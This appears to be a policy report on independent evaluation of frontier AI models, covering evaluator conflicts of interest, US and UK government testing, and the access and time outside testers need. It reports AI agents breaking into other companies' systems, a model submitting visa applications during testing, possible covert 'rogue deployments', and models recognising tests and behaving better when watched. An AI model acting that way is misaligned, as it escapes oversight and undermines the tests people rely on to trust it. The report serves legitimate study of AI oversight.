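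Fear of losing access favours a mild report, while the search for attention favours a dramatic one. These pressures are unlikely to cancel out exactly. A company-funded contractor with no public profile mostly has to worry about losing access, while an organisation that raises money from people worried about AI has more reason to seek attention.

### Proposed cures

Evaluators respond to these criticisms partly by pointing to their published work. In November 2026, while its staff were working in Anthropic's offices, METR published its doubts about whether the company's models were still below an early warning threshold. This is better evidence of independence than a policy document. But both sides thought the risk was low, so this one disagreement does not show what would happen if METR wanted a release stopped.

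The AI Evaluator Forum also proposed stricter rules in its September 2026 letter. Frontier companies would not own or govern embedded evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Companies could redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only through a time-limited process. The Forum also called for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

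Paying testers the same whatever they find is the easiest of these to adopt, and OpenAI says it already does this. It solves only part of the problem, because a company that pays in full for a critical report can still hire someone else next time. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have an incentive to please them.

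A ban on financial ties goes further. METR, the clearest example, refuses company money, but if every evaluator did the same, the field would depend even more on the few philanthropies that already dominate it. A complete ban on staff who have worked for developers would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. Longer disclosure periods have fewer drawbacks. Bak-Coleman points to the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with ties to a competitor join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1 could adopt both rules, and extend them to pending job offers, without shrinking the pool of evaluators.

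Pooled funding puts money from many sources into one fund, so that no single donor or company chooses the evaluator. METR already gets some of its income from such funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy. Pooling helps less if the same few people supply most of the money. Requiring every developer to pay into a fund that a public body distributes would make evaluators more financially independent of their customers. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a public body negotiates access for evaluators and so can also see the contracts.

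The idea of rotating evaluators comes from accountancy, where American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Rotation would limit how close evaluators get to the company they work in. But evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems, and there are few replacements. Rotating individuals is more practical for now than rotating organisations. The forum has asked each company to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This might achieve some of the same benefit sooner, if the evaluators do not all have the same funders.

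Leicht would separate the people who test models from the people who campaign for testing. Evaluators would become ordinary businesses, hired by governments or civil society groups with no stake in the industry. This would weaken the charge that evaluators lobby for their own income, but it would also expose them to the commercial pressure that Thurnherr and colleagues describe, unless developers could no longer choose their evaluators. An evaluator's independence therefore depends more on who hires it than on whether it makes a profit.

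### Which organisation should write which test

No kind of organisation is best for every test. Thurnherr and colleagues, a group led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose criteria for deciding who should develop an evaluation, as distinct from who should run it. They first ask who has the skills, secret information, model access and money needed. Among those candidates, they prefer whoever can produce a good test quickly and is independent enough for the size of the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, it matters whether a public body could tell that the test was bad.

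They apply the criteria to two biological tests and one cyber test.

| | Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Help for novices using unclassified information | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Close examination of the model and its safeguards | Trial with human participants | Attacks through ordinary inputs and outputs |
| Specialist skill | High | High | Medium |
| Secret information | Classified | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity |
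| Special model access | Extensive | None | None |
| Possible harm to others | High | High | High |
| Existing standardisation | Low | Medium | Low |
| Best developer | Government institutes | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps companies | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps companies |

The trial with novices mainly requires knowledge of biology, so SecureBio or a university laboratory could design it. Government has no special advantage, because the trial needs no classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several groups because there are many uncertain routes to a weapon and few people know how to test them. They would also consider requiring companies to develop their own tests that outsiders can verify. They assume that such a trial is relatively cheap, which seems optimistic, and a higher cost would strengthen the case for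 public money. If the developer plans to let anyone download the model, the designers will also need deeper access, because attackers could retrain it.

A private company such as Irregular could also write the cyber test, because many people outside government understand computer security, and testers who attack a model through its ordinary interface do not need to see inside it. The weak point is the lack of an agreed method, without which a public body would find it hard to tell a good cyber test from a poor one. Funding several groups helps here too, since large differences between their results would reveal a problem.

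The answer changes if the test is meant to show whether a model such as OpenAI's Astra can break into real, well-protected systems. A realistic test might need details of how banks or power companies defend themselves, as well as a version of the model without safeguards. It would then score much closer to the advanced biological weapons test on secrecy and access, and a government institute with security-cleared staff would be a better fit under the criteria, perhaps with private specialists under contract.

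## What do governments test themselves?

Governments mainly test for dangers to national security, because they know things about these dangers that private testers don't. To judge whether a model would help someone make an advanced weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, who is trying and what has stopped them so far. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that detailed work on routes to harm often requires highly sensitive information about the routes and the people who might take them. Staff with security clearance can build that information into a test.

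Unlike private evaluators, governments can also pass laws that make a company hand over a model or keep it off the market. So far these powers matter mostly as a threat, because the British and American testing institutes both work by agreement with developers.

The institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need developers as clients, but governments have interests of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directing American national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that hopes to use a model for hacking may welcome a high score in hacking tests. This would not necessarily distort the measurement, but it could affect what the agency publishes and how it responds to the result.

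### What the British institute tests, and when

UK AISI wrote its *Early lessons* in its first year, when it had tested only a handful of models. It focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, judging this roughly by the computing power used to train them. It conceded that this could miss other dangerous systems, such as a small model trained specially for biology.

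The institute already tested some models before release and some afterwards, but it thought testers should ideally test a model again whenever its risk was likely to have risen. This might happen during training, if the model becomes more capable than the previous best, or after release, if the developer gives it web search or lets customers retrain it. Outsiders can also publish a better way of running a model as an agent, which can make it more dangerous even if its developer hasn't changed it.

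Its priorities were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society such as manipulation, systems that act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. It looked for severe harms where government knowledge would help and its work would not repeat that of others.

Each test was meant to follow from a particular route to harm. If the concern is misuse by a novice, testers should ask questions as a novice would, perhaps taken from recordings of novices using a model. Tests also need to cover the whole route, because the institute found that models' scores varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area was little reassurance about the others. The institute hoped eventually to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold.

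Testers often had little time before a release, so the institute piloted a form of staged testing with three tiers.

| Tier | When testers use it | What they do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | First, to find possible concerns quickly | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | The light tier suggests a worrying increase over the previous best model | Manual elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
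| Elevated | There is a large jump in ability, or the standard tier raises concerns | Full expert testing, and sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

This is close to the two-stage design that Anthropic proposed in 2024, except that an outsider runs the screen as well as the in-depth tests, so a developer can't pick a lenient screen. The screen may still miss things. The institute said that its light tier had low accuracy and might not show everything a model could do, and it listed as an open question how often the lower tiers would miss something that a higher tier would catch.

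The trigger for the standard tier also has a gap. It depends on how a model compares with the previous best, which saves work when a second company only catches up with the first. But the second company may have much weaker safeguards, so someone should test those even if the model's abilities are not new.

The institute's staff saved time by designing and reviewing their tests, and drafting the report, before they received the model. Preparing in advance also makes it harder to choose which results to emphasise after seeing them. Another option was to do most of the testing on an earlier, similar model, but the institute had no precise definition of "similar".

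### CAISI's agreements and its troubles

The American testing unit started as the US AI Safety Institute and later became CAISI. In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

In CAISI's first agreements, made in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier company. CAISI added more of these companies in 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

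Reports in June 2026 suggested that the administration had cut back CAISI's role and its public reporting. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, supports the claim about public reporting. According to the story, the center has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

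The claim about CAISI's role is partly right. An executive order of 2 June put the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, in charge of deciding which models count as covered. The order requires other officials only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, and does not mention CAISI. But CAISI still helps test models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and it continues to develop new tests.

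One of these is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because a procedure for making a useful substance may also make a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

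The refusal results are more useful because they show a weakness that developers can fix. A Scale researcher said the aim was to study how much a novice gains from a model, but a question set can't measure that unless novices take part. Scale announced the results rather than CAISI, so DualChem is only a small exception to CAISI's silence.

CAISI has little money and no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

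Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, though outsiders would have a chance of noticing political interference if the center published its reports.

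Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but a president could still leave it without a director.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to set up the testing arrangements, in consultation with other officials.

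Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish anything.

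Companies have to ask the government whether a model is covered, whereas under a law based on computing power they could work that out themselves. Section 3(b) therefore provides for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

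This sequence is meant to give defenders a head start. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the government and infrastructure companies want to find and repair those flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Section 2(d) set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs.

The period lasts at most 30 days and ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. UK AISI's early estimates suggest that the light and standard tiers would take two to four weeks if run one after the other. A full 30 days would cover both but leave little time for the elevated tier, which takes several more weeks. The government would have to start the elevated tier at once, without waiting for the other two, or continue it while partners used the model.

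Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so developers can't rely on it to challenge a designation they consider wrong, nor can members of the public rely on it to demand a test.

The benchmark works somewhat like the screening stage of two-stage testing, since it identifies which models to examine more closely. A screen should miss as little as possible, but this one misses any model whose developer chooses not to submit it. The order also does not specify what officials should do during the 30 days or what happens if they find something alarming.

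### What is known of the unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework for voluntary AI safety tests was finished. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

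The US government's voluntary tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not said when companies would start using the framework. The White House had still not released the document on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

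Evidence of how officials have used the framework is indirect. In September a senior official said that US policy had been to review every new frontier model before foreign partners got it. Anthropic limited its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations and said that it was working with the government to widen access. Both fit the order's sequence, in which the government gets access before trusted partners. But neither statement mentioned the framework, so officials may have been relying on separate, informal requests.

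They had made such requests before the framework existed. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had started deciding which organisations could use the newest models early (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. That may be legally true, even if companies find its requests hard to refuse.

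### Who checks the NSA's judgement?

The NSA plays a large part in setting the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the relevant technical skill can catch the agency's errors. The objection is somewhat overstated, because the NSA has to consult CISA, which knows a great deal about cybersecurity. But CISA also helps design the process, and the NSA can ignore its advice.

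The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Several already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved, and have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist.

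The proposal would probably improve the technical work, and it deals well with the conflict of interest that private evaluators face, but it does less to make assessors independent of government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A center might hesitate to tell its main customer that its benchmark was bad. Letting CAISI or Congress choose the assessor would help, as would giving assessors the right to report disagreements to a congressional committee that can read classified material.

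A second opinion is most valuable on models that the NSA is about to clear. If the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, the government and infrastructure companies may lose their head start, a more serious loss than the few weeks a developer may lose if the NSA wrongly designates a harmless one.

The federation separately proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and without public criteria a bank that was refused access can't tell whether it failed a security requirement or lacked political connections.

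### Secrecy

*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, makes the libertarian case against the framework. Londoño argues that people want evaluations because a second opinion gives them some reason to trust a company's claims, and that they can't get this if the criteria, companies, trusted partners and results are all secret. Critics may suspect favouritism when officials clear a model, or a political grudge when they object to one. He also asks whether a company that made a false safety claim would still be liable for damage after the government had approved its model.

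There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A realistic cyber test may contain details of how real systems fail, and attackers can learn from detailed results which model to use. Secret questions also stay useful for longer. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues that models learn tests that circulate widely, so governments need their own. For similar reasons, UK AISI asks developers to guarantee that they won't record its test questions. Companies may also reveal more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep the information confidential.

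None of this explains why the White House should hide the whole framework. Londoño accepts that officials should protect anything that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to conceal the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. Hiding the definition gains the government little in a voluntary system, because a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to take part. If the system were compulsory, it would be a serious concern that a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

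The White House could publish the definition, the types of skill it tests, who runs the tests, and how many models it has examined and designated, while keeping the questions and detailed scores secret. UK AISI went further in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gave the number of attempts, the budget and the success rate without giving attackers a usable method.

### Only hacking, and only for volunteers

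The framework covers one of the four areas in which Anthropic's chief executive wants compulsory tests. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology. The Congressional Research Service sees federal policy shifting from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks.

Cyber is a useful place to start because the threat is immediate, the NSA knows the subject, and success is easier to score than in biology. But a test of hacking skill will miss some of the incidents that have worried the public. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, nobody had told them to attack that company. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that, while under test, submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department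 form, which takes almost no hacking skill. To anticipate such behaviour, testers would have to examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

For these wider risks, the administration is relying on companies and private auditors. In September, Trump and AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 3 December, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord isn't binding, and in November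 the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's voluntary tests could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline, so the government may learn mostly about companies that need the least oversight.

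Voluntary testing has advantages while the science is young. The government can start at once and change its methods without asking Congress to amend a law. Developers who cooperate willingly may also disclose weaknesses that a legal demand would not have uncovered. UK AISI has relied on such cooperation and found, among other things, the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Making testing compulsory too early could write a poor test into law. CAISI could also hardly examine every frontier model thoroughly on its present budget.

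It is also debatable how voluntary the American framework is. In June the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so developers know that it may act against them outside the framework. This pressure probably increases participation, but it also gives companies some of the burdens of a licensing system without usual protections such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Both Londoño, who opposes heavy regulation, and campaigners who want much more of it could reasonably prefer a clear law, though they would disagree about its requirements.

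### The request to test in America first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the government made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

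Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK government's institute, UK AISI, although METR, a private American non-profit, had ten business days with the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice in a month not submitted a model, and connected the request with the models that both companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. UK AISI could test the public version of a model like Opus 5.5 after its launch, but too late to get a problem fixed before release. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, because only selected American organisations could use it.

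A government can reasonably want to protect its own systems first, and each additional tester is another place a model could leak from. But the request also deprived the United States of useful help, because UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and a good record of finding weaknesses in American models. The two governments could have tested at the same time without delaying each other.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report. The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require them to, and this administration or a later one could make the request again.

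### Could countries accept one another's results?

Most countries can't afford an institute like Britain's, and developers would rather not repeat the same tests for dozens of governments. Countries could save money by accepting each other's results, which is known as mutual recognition. The British and American institutes have laid some of the groundwork. They signed a memorandum of understanding and started to organise joint testing in UK AISI's first year, and have since used the same simulated network attack to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. Mutual recognition would be a bigger commitment than joint testing, because each country would rely on tests it had no part in running.

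To rely on an American result, British officials would need to know which version of the model the Americans tested, what tools and budget they gave it, and what score they considered dangerous. The NSA's benchmark is classified. Britain, as a close intelligence partner, might be allowed to see it, but most countries would have to take the conclusion on trust. The order does not mention sharing assessments with foreign governments.

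Governments can more easily accept another country's finding that a model is unsafe than its finding that a model is safe. If American testers find an attack that defeats a model's safeguards, British testers can confirm it by trying the same attack. If the Americans find nothing, the British can't tell whether the model is safe or the search was weak. Countries could therefore agree to share and act on each other's warnings long before they accept each other's safety clearances.

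Full recognition would also give up the benefit of a second test. Suppose two institutes each catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and their misses are independent. If both test every model and either can raise the alarm, they catch 99 per cent. If one adopts the other's result, they catch only 90 per cent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because institutes that share methods tend to miss the same things. Two testers also raise more false alarms. For a danger as serious as a pandemic, though, a second test could easily be worth the money.

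The September request gives countries a practical reason not to depend entirely on American tests. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and for about two weeks its government made even Britain wait behind others. A country without its own testers would have had no way to check what it was told. Smaller countries could share an institute and use it mainly to check a sample of foreign results, much as outsiders can check a sample of the models that a company's screen has cleared.

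## What access do outside testers need?

A tester can only report on what the developer lets it see. In September 2026, METR had ten business days to query Claude Opus 5.5 through a programming interface. A month later, a METR team was working with what Anthropic calls "employee-like access" to the company itself, which let it answer very different questions.

Limited access weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a tester who finds no problems may have lacked the time, tools or information to find them.

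### From the public product to the company's records

Anyone with an account can test the public product. This shows what an ordinary user can make the model do, including whether a particular trick gets past the safeguards. But when the model refuses, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability, has learned to decline, or a separate filter blocked the request. Ordinary accounts also limit the number of requests, sometimes to too few for a statistically sound result.

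Testing before release leaves time to fix a problem, but the tester has to trust that the company will release the version it submitted. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a company could submit a cautious version and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. A dishonest company could still give two versions the same identifier, so they hope that cryptography will eventually make it possible to prove that the released version is the one that was tested.

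A "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, lets testers measure the model's ability directly. If testers can also switch off the filters around the model, they can measure how much the safeguards achieve by comparing results with and without them. They still have to trust that the developer removed the refusals completely without making the model less capable.

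The model's unedited reasoning helps to explain a low score, since it may show that the model misunderstood the task, declined it, or chose to do badly. But it is hard to know whether the written reasoning actually drives the answer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how METR approached this problem at several companies. METR used information about the models' architecture, which showed that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. It also measured models' performance on four benchmarks without reasoning, and obtained statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR's confidence in what it read therefore rested partly on what the companies told it.

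Testers who can fine-tune a model, or train it further, can see what it could do after a customer or a thief had adapted it. Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that safety training has hidden. If no hidden ability appears, the tester knows only that this particular training method didn't bring one out.

Testers with this level of access may also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who samples 100 answers has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance. A tester who can see token probabilities can calculate the 1-in-1,000 probability from a single pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in many ways. If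 the model reasons before answering, the probability also depends on that reasoning.

With access to a model's internals, testers can look for signs that don't appear in its output. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Testers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise a pattern in the activations that tends to appear when the model is being deceptive, for example. They can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. With this access, testers mainly have to trust their own interpretation, since a probe may have learned to recognise something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself.

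None of this shows how the company uses the model or what the company already knows about it. To learn that, testers need documents, interviews and access to the company's systems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with the private report could have known how close the estimate was to two.

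Company information also helps testers judge whether a model could misbehave without being caught. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* combined tests of internal models with non-public information about how four companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust. METR could not have established the opportunity by testing the models alone.

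At this level testers depend on the company to show them everything relevant. The companies in that project could also withdraw without the public finding out, for example if they disliked where the work was heading, as long as they had not yet approved the use of their non-public information. Even deep access may not settle the question. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's later assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it.

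### Three levels of access

Developers and testers often describe access vaguely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At AL1, testers get minimal information and "black-box" access, which means they see only the model's inputs and outputs. At AL2, they get substantial information and "grey-box" access, which includes a limited view of the model's internals. At AL3, they get comprehensive information and full "white-box" access. Some writers call any access beyond ordinary outputs white-box, including access to unedited reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues count as black-box.

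| | AL1 | AL2: everything in AL1, plus | AL3: everything in AL1 and AL2, plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries through an interface; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; unedited reasoning; filters that testers can switch on and off | Fine-tuning on any data; changes to how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients (how small internal changes affect the output) and logits (raw scores for each possible token); fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to the filters |
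| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included topics that have both harmless and harmful uses; the specification of intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing more | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the company selected the data and made it safe |
| Deployment | Standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Configuration of its connections to tools and data; settings used when it runs | Design of the software that runs it as an agent, including how this filters outside information |
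| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the company's tests, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of measures; accuracy and performance figures; design of filters, monitors and refusals | Nothing more | Filter thresholds; safety datasets, including attack prompts; rules on employees' access |
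| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the result, or cases where technology can protect the developer's secrets |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, as the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

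A company can offer AL1 on one row and AL3 on another, so a single label may mislead. AL1 is meant to offer minimal information, but it includes safeguard design details, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial information. METR had ten days with Opus 5.5, half of what AL1 requires, even though AL1 is meant to be the minimum.

The labels are already used inconsistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels but puts the model's unedited reasoning and standing instructions in AL2. A developer that promises "AL1 access" could therefore withhold the reasoning and still cite a published definition, so a contract should list the items testers will be able to access.

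### Time, computing and help

Testers given a powerful interface may not have time to use it. The table shows some recent testing periods. Most of the figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen collected system cards and evaluators' reports, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The last figure is from METR.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
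|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. This is the only case here that comes near 20 business days. The list may not be typical, because it leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody published. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests.

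Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. It had received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried all-clear, but it left them without a finding from one of the main specialists in deceptive behaviour.

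More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Token probabilities save time because testers need fewer samples, and good documentation saves them from rediscovering what the company already knows. But testers with only three days would get little use from a thousand pages of internal reports.

Computing budgets are harder to compare because evaluators rarely publish them. METR, for instance, does not say how many tokens companies have given it. But ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated corporate network could use a billion tokens, and a tester with far fewer might make the model look safer than it is.

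Help from the developer's engineers also matters, because a model running in badly configured software looks weaker than it is. Some help takes little effort to provide, such as OpenAI's setup guide for Codex, which METR used when testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the developer appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that tests for loss of control can no longer rely on inputs and outputs, because models often recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without writing it down. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview, it found written signs of this awareness in 0.8 per cent of cases and internal signs in 6.5 per cent. A newer method, which translates activations into text, found signs 16 per cent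 of the time when the model had written nothing about being tested.

Apollo also has evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Anthropic found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat when it suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

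Apollo therefore asks for at least unedited reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It wants testers to get activations by default whenever they reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or is deliberately underperforming, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. If a developer can suppress test awareness in its own evaluations, outsiders should be able to do the same through what Apollo calls a steerable endpoint. More generally, outsiders should have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

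The evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment shows that behaviour can depend heavily on test awareness, but it required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, not access to its activations. The Mythos Preview figures concern activations, but they show that hidden awareness is more common than written awareness, not that it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's suppression experiments connect activations to behaviour, although suppressing a pattern may also disturb the model in other ways.

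The request for equal access is the best justified. Anthropic ran the internal experiments on its own models, so outsiders without similar access have to take its results on trust. If a developer uses a method in its safety case, it can't easily argue that the method is useless to outside testers.

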